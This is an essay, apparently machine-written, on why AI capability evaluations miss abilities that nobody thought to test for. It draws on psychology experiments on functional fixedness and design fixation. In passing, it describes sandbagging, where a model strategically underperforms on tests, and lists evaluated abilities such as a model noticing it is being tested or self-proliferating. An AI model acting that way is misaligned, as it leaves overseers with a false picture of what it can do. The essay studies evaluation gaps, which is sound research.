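# Why evaluators fail to test for capabilities they have never seen used

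## What capability evaluators do and how an ability gets missed

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent groups also run their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Developers need the tests because they don't program a model's abilities one by one. The abilities form while a large neural network is trained on enormous amounts of text and other data, and developers discover them afterwards, sometimes much later.

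Testers can only test for uses they have thought of. An unconceived use is something harmful that a model could help with but that no one on the team has thought to ask of it. No test for that use exists, so the model can complete its evaluation without the ability coming up. Researchers have published concerns about this gap since at least 2023, but nobody seems to have measured its size, and there are several more ordinary explanations for why testers miss abilities.

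### How an evaluation is built

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. Evaluators identify ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do those tasks. Success triggers some action, such as holding back the release.

Evaluators work out the routes by writing threat models, which describe who might cause harm with a model, how, and which abilities they would need. A gang that wants to extort companies has to get into corporate networks, so evaluators add network intrusion to the list of abilities to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early list of nine such abilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development,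 situational awareness (for instance, whether a model can tell that it is being tested) and self-proliferation (whether a model could break out of its local environment and pay for its own computing power). The paper describes the list as non-exhaustive.

To find out whether a model could rob a company, evaluators build a proxy task instead of letting it attack a real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and divided the attack on it into 32 steps. AISI scores a model by how many steps it completes. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model averaged 16.

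The score also depends on how much effort the evaluators put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, examples or further training to draw out a model's best performance on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

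AISI has since built harder networks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of whether a model could find and exploit an attack path on its own in Zero Energy, a network that had gone through a security design review and whose builders had not planted a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these figures measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

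The score depended on reaching the goal, so the models could find their own route into Zero Energy and nobody at AISI had to think of it. But someone still had to think of the goal. A test can therefore allow any route and still cover only the one ability its designers had in mind.

In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately probe a model for harmful or unexpected behaviour. It is looser than testing with a benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines roughly as a set of test data plus a way of scoring the answers. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, while a red team can change course as it learns how a particular model behaves. Some red teams explore without a fixed list of abilities to check, and this open-ended testing seems the most likely to reveal a use nobody has thought of. But the *International AI Safety Report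 2026* (2026) warns that a team's make-up and instructions can significantly influence which risks it covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as a pillar of risk assessment but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into the simulated network, it can break into networks of that sort, and no later result takes that back. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound: the model can do at least this much. (The success has to be genuine. On multiple-choice tests, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models can reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores.)

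Failing a test does not set an upper bound on what a model can do. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have chosen the wrong prompt, withheld a tool or stopped too early. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has reached a model's best performance. A latent capability is something a trained model can already do but that nobody has yet got it to show. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that researchers have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

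Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies how differently a success and a clean result bear on whether a model can produce some harmful output at all, under any procedure. If a procedure has probability ε of raising an alarm on a model that lacks the ability, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has it by 1/ε. When ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold. A clean result barely changes the odds if the output is rare.

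Much of Kaur's paper, however, defends clean results against people who think them worthless. If a harmful output would turn up in 1% of prompts, then 299 independent prompts without one bring the chance of wrongly clearing the model below 5%. At one in 10,000 the same assurance takes about 30,000 prompts. What matters more generally is how well the procedure separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a run of the procedure draws out the harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. After n independent clean runs, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

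[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, a single clean run cuts the odds ninefold.

If nobody has conceived of a use, no part of the procedure attempts it, so q₁ and q₀ in that expression are both zero, barring a lucky accident. The factor is then exactly 1, however large n grows. A thousand clean tests of other things give no direct evidence about this use, though they may give some indirect evidence, since a model that fails at all similar tasks is less likely to have the untested ability. Kaur also asks evaluators for a positive control, meaning a reference model that definitely has the ability, so that they can check whether their procedure would catch it. Evaluators can't build a positive control for a use that nobody has thought of.

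Gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden capability exists, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

### Five ways to miss an ability

Testers can miss an ability for at least five reasons, and the cure for one is often useless against another.

Evaluators may miss an ability because nobody has thought of that use for the model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data. It might identify biological threats that humans miss, which no human-written threat model would then include.

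A team may also think of a use but dismiss it as implausible or not worth a week's work. Barnett and Thiergart describe something like this when they warn of capabilities that evaluators "initially thought were implausible". Outsiders can't tell a dismissed use from one nobody thought of, because neither results in a test. But more imagination won't help a team that already had the idea and rejected it.

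Under-elicitation happens when the team tries the right task but fails to draw out an ability the model has. It is probably the best documented of the five, because researchers can rerun the same model with better prompts or tools and measure the difference.

The model may also strategically underperform on the test, which is usually called sandbagging. Researchers have produced this in experiments. Training can have a similar effect without any strategy. A model trained to refuse hacking requests will score badly at hacking, which is one reason to test with the safeguards off, as AISI did. Some researchers propose overcoming sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task. Barnett and Thiergart object that this fails for kinds of threats humans haven't identified, because nobody has examples to train on.

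Finally, the model may not have had the ability when evaluators tested it, in which case their finding was correct at the time. The model can gain the ability later if someone connects it to a new tool or trains it further.

Poor elicitation and failures of conception can overlap. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, could significantly improve its performance. Shevlane and colleagues use this as their example of "capability overhang", their term for models having capabilities that the research community does not realise are there. In one sense this was poor elicitation, because GPT-3 itself had not changed. But the elicitation was poor because nobody had thought of prompting the model that way, so a failure of conception can involve the prompting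 method as well as the use.

### Some bookkeeping

Suppose that a model does have some harmful ability on the day of the test. For evaluators to find it on purpose, somebody must conceive the use, the team must decide to try it, and the attempt must draw the ability out:

P(found) = P(conceived) × P(tried if conceived) × P(drawn out if tried)

This is the chain rule of probability, so the steps don't have to be independent. Failing to think of a use lowers P(conceived), and dismissing one lowers P(tried if conceived). Poor elicitation and sandbagging lower P(drawn out if tried). The formula doesn't cover abilities that arrive later or that a tester finds while looking for something else.

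Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators think of 40% of harmful uses, test for 80% of those, and elicit the ability in 90% of those tests. They then find 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.29, or 29% of the harmful abilities. Perfect elicitation would raise this to 32%, while doubling the share of uses they think of would raise it to 58%. Improving only testing and elicitation could never raise it above 40%, because evaluators cannot deliberately find an ability whose use they never thought of.

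Other invented values lead to the opposite conclusion. With conception at 0.9, trying at 0.8 and elicitation at only 0.3, the evaluators find 22%. Perfect conception would raise that to 24%, while doubling the success of elicitation would raise it to 43%. So the formula alone doesn't show that evaluators should worry about imagination. That depends on the real values and on how hard it is to raise each one, which the formula leaves out.

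P(conceived) is also the hardest of the three to estimate, because its denominator is the full set of harmful things a model can do, and nobody has that list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the uncharacterised part a "conceptual remainder" rather than a measurable inventory. At best, researchers can look back at abilities that were discovered late and ask which step failed in each case.

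### Is conception the weak step?

Shevlane and colleagues list "unknown threat models" as a limitation of their own evaluation proposal. They say it is hard to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme risk, especially with highly capable models, which could find creative strategies of their own. They also expect that users might find new applications after release, and want developers to watch for these and write new evaluations in response.

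Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, say more bluntly that one of the fundamental limits on evaluation is evaluators' ability to know which capabilities to investigate. In *Declare and Justify*, they had already asked regulators to make developers state and defend three assumptions about tests of existing models: that they have considered all the relevant threats, that the proxy tasks are valid and that the elicitation is adequate.

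They consider the assumption about threats less hopeless in some cases than in others. For human misuse, evaluators need to find only what malicious people would find, which is hard but gives them a standard to meet. An AI system acting on its own might notice routes that no human would. This distinction matters for any explanation based on human psychology. If the same habit of mind hid a use from both testers and attackers, the miss would do little harm until some person or system found the use. But attackers and ordinary users outnumber testers and have all the time after release to find it.

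These are informed judgements, not measurements. None of the three papers estimates P(conceived) or compares it with the other terms. If P(conceived) is low, fixation is only one possible reason. Psychologists use the term functional fixedness when people who have an object's usual use in mind struggle to see a new one, and a tester who thinks of a language model as a chatbot or a coding assistant could have the same difficulty. The tester could equally be short of time, not know enough chemistry, or be following rules that direct them to a handful of named risks. Or there may be so many possible uses that even a tester with no fixation would miss most of them.

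The open questions are whether conception is the weak step and whether fixation makes it weak. No study appears to have measured fixation in people who test models for dangerous capabilities. The closest evidence on the second question comes from experiments in which people had to solve a problem with ordinary objects.

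## Experiments on seeing new uses for familiar objects

Karl Duncker, a Gestalt psychologist, asked people to fix candles to a wall so that they could burn. He supplied candles, matches, tacks and some small boxes. A good solution is to tack a box to the wall and stand a candle on it. Some people got the materials inside the boxes, and others got them next to empty boxes. *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) recounts that people who got full boxes were less likely to use a box as a platform, and slower when they did. Duncker attributed this to functional fixedness, meaning that the full boxes had fixed people's minds on a box's usual use as a container.

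Duncker tried five tasks, including the candle task, and saw the effect in four of them. But his groups were small, and Terborg (1968), in *Dissipation of Functional Fixedness by Means of Conceptual Grouping Tasks*, notes that he reported no tests of statistical significance and that some differences between his groups were unrelated to how people had first encountered the object. In 1952, Robert Adamson repeated three of the problems with more people and tighter controls. In all three, people who had first encountered the object in its normal role took longer to find the unusual use. In the candle problem, people given empty boxes were about twice as likely to succeed.

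### Strings and water jars

Solving Norman Maier's two-string problem requires a similar change of view. Two cords hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution is to tie something heavy to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz used this problem in 1951 with two possible weights, an electrical switch and an electrical relay. Beforehand, some people had wired up a circuit using the switch and others using the relay. They tended to choose as their weight the object they had not used in the circuit, while people with no such practice chose each about equally often. When the experimenters asked for reasons, people argued that the object they had picked was obviously better for the job, unaware that a few minutes of wiring had biased their choice.

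Abraham Luchins studied fixed methods instead of fixed objects. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, give one of his problems from 1942: measure out exactly 100 units of water using jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. You fill the largest jug, then pour off the 21 once and the 3 twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After giving people several problems that could be solved by the same method, Luchins asked them to measure 18 units using jugs of 15, 39 and 3. The practised method still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but so does adding 15 and 3. Most people who had practised used the long method, while nearly everyone who hadn't practised used the short one. Psychologists call this persistence with a familiar method "mental set" or the "Einstellung effect".

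Pressure seems to make people more fixed on familiar uses and methods. Luchins told one group of schoolchildren that their test was timed and would affect their grades, then gave them a problem that the method they had practised couldn't solve. Only 3 of the 98 solved it. In 1962, Sam Glucksberg found that people offered a cash prize for solving the candle problem quickly did worse than people offered nothing, as long as the boxes were full.

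If you try to tack a candle straight to a wall, it falls off, and you know you need another idea. In the jug problems, the long method gives the right answer every time, so nothing prompts you to look for a better one. A team that runs its usual capability tests is more like someone using the long jug method, because the tests produce usable scores whether or not the team has overlooked something.

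### How the first idea gets in the way

Psychologists usually explain fixedness as a failure to retrieve something from memory. In the account that German and Defeyter describe, a person working on the candle problem may well search memory for something that could act as a platform, which has to be flat and sturdy. But the person has stored the box under the properties that make it a good container, such as opening and shutting, so the search misses it.

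To get unstuck, the person has to describe the object to themselves differently. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson suggested how this could work for someone who needs to use a hammer as a pendulum weight in the two-string problem. They move from "hammer" up to the more general "tool" and "artifact", then down to "clock" and "pendulum".

Some evidence suggests that people who fail the candle problem never register the box as a separate object. When Glucksberg asked people to recall the objects on the table, those who had solved the problem mentioned the box earlier and tended to list it on its own, while those who had failed often recalled "a box of tacks". In 2003, Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave Stanford students a written version of the problem, and 23% solved it. When the instructions had phrases such as "box of matches" underlined, 55% solved it.

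The best evidence on attention comes from chess experiments described in Scientific American. Researchers gave master players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked them to find the quickest. One was the smothered mate, a well-known sequence of five moves, and the other took only three. Once the players had noticed the smothered mate, they seemed unable to find the shorter one. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players found the three-move solution, so they had the skill to see it all along.

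Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that when expert players worked on a problem of this kind, the first idea that came to mind drew their eyes towards information that fitted it and away from information that didn't. This happened even while the players believed they were looking for alternatives. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, also tracked the eyes of expert and novice players and describe familiar solutions blocking better ones.

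If testers are anything like chess players here, their report that they looked hard for other risks is weak evidence that they did. The experiments don't show that testers are like this. A chess player has one move to choose and can see the board, while a testing team has several members and weeks to work but no board to look at. Still, honest effort did not protect the players, and there's no obvious reason it would protect testers.

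It's less clear whether greater skill makes people more fixed. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, discuss the idea that expertise makes thinking rigid because procedures become automatic. A chess beginner who has never seen a smothered mate can't be distracted by it, but is also less likely to find the three-move mate. This is therefore no argument for hiring testers who know nothing about the subject.

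### Children, the Shuar and chimpanzees

If fixedness comes from knowing what objects are for, people who know less about their uses should show less fixedness. German and Defeyter tested this on 60 children aged five to seven. Each child had to help a toy bear reach a toy lion on a high shelf, using bricks, a box and some odds and ends. A tower of all the bricks was too short, so the child had to turn the box over and build the tower on top of it. Half the children saw the box with the other objects inside it, and half saw it empty.

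| Age | Full box: solved | Full box: mean time | Empty box: solved | Empty box: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45 s | 80% | 56 s |
| 6 | 60% | 114 s | 90% | 51 s |
| 7 | 40% | 115 s | 89% | 29 s |

The times cover only the children who solved the problem. Seven-year-olds were the fastest group with an empty box and the slowest with a full one, while a full box did not slow the five-year-olds at all. Each figure came from ten children or fewer, so this pattern could have been due to chance. But the same researchers repeated the experiment with 100 children and found a bigger difference. Among seven-year-olds, 18% solved the problem with a full box and 89% with an empty one. For five-year-olds, the figures were 64% and 65%.

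German and Defeyter think young children have a looser idea of what an object is for. In earlier studies, experimenters described an object that someone had made to trap bugs but that people now used to collect raindrops. Adults mostly said it was for trapping bugs. Five-year-olds chose each answer equally often, as if any deliberate use counted. The other possibility is that five-year-olds don't know that boxes are normally for holding things, so they have nothing to overcome. German and Defeyter find this less likely because four-year-olds can describe what many everyday objects do, but the researchers had no direct evidence about boxes.

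Younger children do worse than older ones on some inventive problems. In *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011) put a peanut at the bottom of a tube, and children could reach it only by adding water until it floated up. Only 8% of four-year-olds solved this, compared with 58% of eight-year-olds.

In *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture* (2005), Tim German and Clark Barrett tested whether fixedness is weaker among people who own few manufactured objects and use each of them for many purposes. Their participants were Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. One task was a version of the box task, and in the other a spoon had to help a toy rabbit cross a river. When the experimenters presented the objects in their usual roles, participants were slower to pick them up for the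 new purpose. They were also slower to finish the spoon task, but not the box task. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on growing up among factory-made goods.

The evidence from chimpanzees is more tentative. In *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees*, Ebel, Völter and colleagues (2024) tested 16 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. Eight used a piece of hose to drink juice on five separate days, while the other eight handled the hose but never drank with it. All 16 then faced a new problem, pushing a banana pellet out of a tube. The hose would work for this, but the stick and string lying nearby would not.

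All eight chimpanzees without drinking experience solved the problem, compared with five of the eight drinkers. With so few animals, that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.2). But the drinkers took significantly longer to solve it (p = 0.007). They touched the hose just as quickly as the others, but six of them sucked on it even though it was dry, while only one of the others did. The pattern was much the same when Ebel and colleagues tested the animals again nine months later.

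Nine months is a long time for the effect of five drinks of juice to last, and in people the effect can fade. Terborg cites a 1954 experiment by Adamson and Donald Taylor in which induced fixedness weakened with time. The chimpanzee result also comes from a single population. Two pilot studies with other tools were inconclusive because too few animals solved the task, and so was a further experiment, for the same reason, in which chimpanzees only watched another chimpanzee drink through a straw. Ebel and colleagues ask for replications with larger samples.

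### How big is the effect?

The main result has held up across many versions of the task, but its size varies widely. In *Can Habits Impede Creativity by Inducing Fixation?*, Ibáñez de Aldecoa, de Wit and Tebbich (2021) gave Dutch students a picture of the candle, the matches and a box of pushpins, and up to eight minutes to type a solution. Of the 69 who didn't already know the answer, 56 (81%) solved it. That is far above Frank and Ramscar's 23%, though the two studies differed in their instructions and materials. We therefore can't use the solution rate from a candle experiment to estimate how often testers miss capabilities.

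In *Functional fixedness in tool use*, Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues (2018) report the findings that are hardest to reconcile with the standard account. They built six mechanical puzzles and a set of unfamiliar tools, and divided 153 students into five groups. Three groups learned a use for each tool that would not help with the puzzles: one by reading, one from a video and one by handling the tools. A fourth group learned the use that would solve the puzzle. For example, the first three groups learned that one tool measured length, while the fourth learned that it propped things up. The fifth group had no training.

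On their first attempts, the students who knew the helpful use solved 53% of the puzzles, while the misled groups solved between 37% and 42%. The students with no training did no better than the misled ones, solving 39%. These figures seem to be clearer evidence that knowing the right use helps than that knowing a wrong one hurts, although Munoz-Rubke and colleagues put misleading knowledge at the core of the effect.

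The helpful training made a reliable difference on only two of the six puzzles, both fairly easy. On the harder puzzles, all five groups did about equally badly. The groups also did not differ on second attempts, perhaps because failing once had pushed people to drop their first idea.

If testing AI models is more like the hard puzzles, testers may miss uses because they are difficult for anyone to think of, even someone new to the models, rather than because of fixation. The second attempts also helped people who had just seen their first idea fail, and testers get no such signal about a use nobody has tried.

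### The goal comes first in the laboratory

In all these experiments, the experimenter supplied the goal. People knew that they had to attach a candle, join two cords or measure out 100 units of water, but they had difficulty seeing that something within reach would do it. An evaluator has the opposite task of starting with the model and thinking of what someone might want to do with it.

*Chapter 10 Problem Solving*, a textbook chapter, defines a problem as any situation that differs from a desired goal. By that definition, a tester who hasn't thought of a harmful use doesn't have a problem yet. Munoz-Rubke and colleagues describe the impasse in functional fixedness as a feeling of not knowing how to proceed. A tester who is missing the goal wouldn't have that feeling and would work through their list to the end.

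Part of an evaluator's work resembles the candle problem. A team whose threat model starts from extortion could still overlook a model's usefulness for some step, such as reading stolen files to find the most embarrassing ones, because they think of the model as a coding assistant. That would be functional fixedness in almost exactly Duncker's sense. The classic experiments are therefore some guide to how teams might miss a means to a harm they have already named, but they provide very little evidence about how often teams fail to name the harm.

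### Asking people for uses

The alternative-uses test, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford devised to measure creativity, reverses the candle problem by giving people an object, such as a brick, but no goal to achieve with it. They list as many different uses for it as they can.

Ibáñez de Aldecoa and colleagues used this test to ask whether familiarity narrows people's ideas. They showed 85 students pictures of six objects, for two minutes each, and told them to avoid the most common uses. The students often used two of the objects (a cup and a pencil) and rarely used two others (a brick and a rope). Hardly any of them had ever used the last two (a bamboo tea whisk and an ancient medical instrument).

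Students listed 29% more uses for the everyday objects than for the unknown ones, but the uses for everyday objects were less varied, scoring 27% lower on what the researchers call flexibility. Flexibility was also lower when students said the usual use had come to mind automatically. This looks like fixation, even though the students had no goal that it could keep them from reaching. Of these results, it is the closest to an evaluator's position. A team that knows chatbots well might write a long list of tests that are mostly variations on a few themes.

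There is a complication in how the researchers measured variety. They sorted all the answers into categories and then calculated, for each student and object:

flexibility = categories this student named ÷ categories that all students together named

If a familiar object draws more ideas from the whole group, the pool of categories may grow, which shrinks each student's share of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each student names 4 of the 40 categories in the pool for a cup, and 3 of the 25 for a tea whisk. The cup scores 0.10 and the whisk 0.12, even though each student named more categories for the cup. So some of the 27% might come from the size of the pool.

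The test can't measure unconceived uses, because the denominator in the same formula contains only uses that at least one student thought of. A use that none of the 85 students thought of would leave every score unchanged. Psychologists don't have a complete list of uses even for a cup, and evaluators don't have one for a model either.

Objects also differ in how easily people find new uses for them. Kroneisen, Kriechbaumer and colleagues (2020), in *How can I use it?*, had 15 people rate 141 objects on a range from having only one use to having many, then picked 16 from each end. Another 37 people had 30 seconds per object to list uses. They averaged 3.89 for the flexible objects, such as string, and 2.97 for the fixed ones, such as a traffic light. A general-purpose language model is presumably more like string, so its new uses should be easier to find, but there would also be more of them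 to miss. The ratings don't distinguish objects whose other uses people overlook from objects that really have few uses.

People think of more uses for an object when they have a situation in mind. Kroneisen and colleagues cite an experiment by Stuart Wilson in which people who imagined being stranded in the wild listed more alternative uses for objects than people in other conditions. A stranded person has goals, such as carrying water or keeping warm, and each goal suggests uses. Threat models might help evaluators in the same way, but only with situations that somebody has thought to describe.

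Alternative-uses tests are limited evidence about how evaluators find capabilities. Scorers accept any use that makes sense for the object, while an evaluator needs uses that are harmful and that the model can perform. Evaluators also can't see what a language model can do by looking at it, the way a student can see from a picture that a brick is heavy and flat. And doing well on these tests doesn't seem to carry over to finding a use when the goal is given. When Munoz-Rubke and colleagues gave their students an alternative-uses test, the scores did not reliably predict who solved the puzzles, but an understanding of everyday physics did. If testing models is similar, knowing a lot about networks or biology may help an evaluator more than a general talent for unusual ideas.

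### Blocked ideas and missing ideas

A person can fail to think of a use because something blocks an idea they already have, or because they never had the idea. The chess masters found the three-move mate as soon as the familiar one was gone, so they must have had the knowledge but been blocked from using it. Someone who had never learned how the pieces move would not find it even after the researchers moved the bishop.

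In the 1950s, Per Saugstad, working partly with Kjell Raaheim, tried to find out which of these explains failures on object problems. As Terborg describes it, they asked college students to list as many functions as possible for various objects, and later gave them a problem that required one of those functions. Students who had listed the necessary function almost always solved the problem, compared with no more than 58% of those who hadn't. Saugstad and Raaheim concluded that people will solve any problem for which they have the necessary functions, which would mean that much apparent fixedness is a lack of available ideas.

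That conclusion goes a bit too far. Many students who hadn't listed the function still solved the problem, so its absence from their list didn't show that they lacked the idea. In Adamson's experiments, everyone had the same boxes, and only the placement of the contents differed. People with full boxes presumably knew as much about boxes as people with empty ones, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they did worse. People seem to fail both when they lack the knowledge and when they have it but don't use it, and a list of uses isn't enough to distinguish the two.

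A tester may know how criminals launder money but never connect this with the model, which they think of as a writing assistant. Looking at the model differently might help them make the connection, and psychologists have tested several methods for prompting such a change. A tester who knows nothing about money laundering needs to learn about it from a colleague or a book. There are also uses that nobody has the concepts for, like the biological threats that Barnett and Thiergart imagine a model finding in genomic data. No expert could suggest these uses, and the experiments with candles or cups aren't relevant to finding them.

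## Experiments on how examples narrow designers' ideas

Psychologists using the candle problem can record little more than whether people find its one good answer and how long they take. A design brief has many possible answers, so researchers can count the kinds of idea people produce and see which kinds they leave out, which is closer to what we want to know about evaluators. In 1991, Jansson and Smith used design briefs to test whether seeing an example narrows people's ideas. They found that it did, and called the effect design fixation, a designer's unintended narrowing of ideas towards examples or known solutions.

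### Copying the flaws

Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. All the students received the brief, and half also received a drawing of a sample design, on the pretext that it showed the format for answers (Condoor and LaVoie, 2007, *Design Fixation*).

The samples had faults. The measuring cup in the drawing lacked the required way to let excess liquid overflow. The coffee cup had a mouthpiece and a leaky straw, although the brief, reproduced in *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out both.

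In *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, Smith reports that both groups produced equal numbers of designs, but the students who had seen a sample were far more likely to include its features. Many of them left out the overflow. They put in straws and mouthpieces even though the experimenters had pointed these out as faults and forbidden them. According to 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), an anonymous outline of the experiments, professional engineers showed the same tendency, though only 13 took part, all from one Texas company.

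The faults matter because people have good reasons to copy a good feature, but it's harder to see why anyone would choose to copy a leaky straw that the brief forbids.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether instructions can stop people from copying examples. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003), in *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, gave the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems to 89 undergraduates with no design expertise. Those who saw a flawed example copied it unless they were told to avoid its flaws. In 1993, however, Smith and two other psychologists asked people to invent toys after seeing three examples, all electronic, that used a ball and involved a lot of exercise. People put these features into their own toys even when the researchers asked for ideas as different from the examples as possible. The researchers also warned one group that such examples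 restrict creativity, but Neroni and Crilly (2020), in *Enhancing creativity by demonstrating individual vulnerability to fixation*, report that the warning didn't help.

Designers can be told to avoid a flaw only if someone knows what it is. The missing overflow is therefore the closest parallel to a use nobody has thought of, because the students copied an omission. Similarly, nobody can warn readers about a gap in a list of risks without first noticing it.

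Smith explains the copying through memory. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again and makes the alternatives harder to recall. If people memorise a list of words and then see some of them at the start of the recall test, they remember fewer of the others. This happens unintentionally. People who had just read "analogy" had great difficulty filling in the missing letters of "allergy", even after being warned not to think about the first word. If the same thing happens with ideas, a partial list of risks could make it harder for a tester to think of other risks they know well.

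### Whose ideas narrow

Terry Purcell and John Gero, at the University of Sydney, at first failed to reproduce the effect with architecture and industrial design students near the start of their training. In Purcell, Williams and Gero's *Fixation Effects*, clear fixation appeared only when both the designers' discipline and the example matched those in the original experiment. Advanced mechanical engineering students did copy the examples.

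Purcell and Gero suspected that people fixate on an example when it uses principles from their own field. A mechanical engineer recognises a mechanical solution and knows how to develop it. Industrial designers' training may also protect them, since it teaches them to look beyond any one domain. If this is right, a security specialist might be more prone than a biologist to copy published cyber tests.

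But two results don't fit well. Chrysikou and Weisberg's undergraduates copied the examples even though they had no design expertise for the examples to match. In *Give design a break*, industrial design students showed signs of fixation after seeing either a picture or a written description of an example. The second result is more relevant to evaluators, who mostly work from written examples. In *Understanding fixation effects in creativity*, Agogue reports an experiment with 142 participants in which different populations became fixated in different ways. It seems safer to conclude this than to conclude that any one profession is immune.

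Examples also narrow the ideas of people who study design. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues describe an experiment they ran at a workshop on how people design things. The 31 participants whose results they analysed were mostly engineering academics. They had 45 minutes to think of ways to shell peanuts in places with no electricity, with a prize for the most solutions. Nine saw only the brief. Another 12 were also shown, as an example, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells, which was complicated, expensive and likely to damage the nuts. The remaining ten saw the press and a page of help, which included analogies such as husking and plucking, and a list of natural energy sources.

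Participants who saw only the press had fewer distinct ideas than those who saw no example (p < 0.02). They also used a larger share of the press's features (p = 0.02), and more of their designs had petrol engines. The page of help seemed to reduce the copying, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.08).

Afterwards, both groups that had seen the press said it had influenced them. Those who had seen it without the page of help tended to think the influence was good. Unlike the chess masters in the previous section, who didn't notice where their attention was going, these academics noticed the influence but mistook it for a good one. An evaluator who finds an earlier test suite helpful could be making the same mistake.

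Experience did seem to bring more ideas. In *Understanding Fixation*, Viswanathan and Linsey (2011) gave the peanut problem to 19 final-year engineering students and compared them with the academics. The academics had more ideas, with or without the example. Viswanathan and Linsey also conclude that experts fixate more, but their evidence for this is thin. The number of copied features did not differ significantly between the groups. Different raters scored the students and the academics, and the two raters differed by 55% on copied features when the researchers compared them. Only the academics were offered a prize.

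Students who had never seen the press used about as many of its features as those who had. Viswanathan and Linsey suggest that its parts were so common that students thought of them first even without seeing it.

### Fewer kinds of idea, but more novel ones

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. On average, people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories. But their ideas were more novel, and the more they copied, the better their solutions tended to be. Novelty and quality improved most when people saw fewer and less common examples. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example may lead people to search one remote part of a problem deeply instead of moving between different parts.

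This is a good bargain for most designers, who need only one excellent product. Crilly (2019), in *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, finds that successful professionals often work this way, developing one or a few concepts in detail instead of exploring widely. If a designer has n ideas with values v₁ to vₙ, what counts is roughly the best of them:

value to the designer = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

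An evaluator's position is different, because every kind of harm that nobody tests for remains a risk however clever the other tests are:

risk left untested = sum of the risks in all categories without a test

Suppose a model's harmful uses fall into ten equally serious categories. One team writes 20 ingenious tests in four categories, and another writes 20 ordinary tests in eight. The first team leaves six categories untested and the second leaves two. The first team might well design a better coffee cup, because a product designer needs only one good idea, but evaluators need tests in every category.

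Novelty still has some value to evaluators, because a deep search from an unusual starting point might find a use nobody has thought of when a broad but conventional search would not. The meta-analysis suggests that a standard set of familiar examples is a poor choice, since it could narrow the range of ideas while adding less novelty than an unusual example would. It doesn't show that evaluators should avoid examples altogether.

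### Is it a mental block?

Examples may appear to narrow designers' ideas without blocking any of them. People usually think of the most common ideas first and reach the unusual ones later. If an example contains a common idea, people who see it can no longer contribute that idea as their own, so they will appear to have explored less than people who didn't see it. *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) calls this the sampling probability effect.

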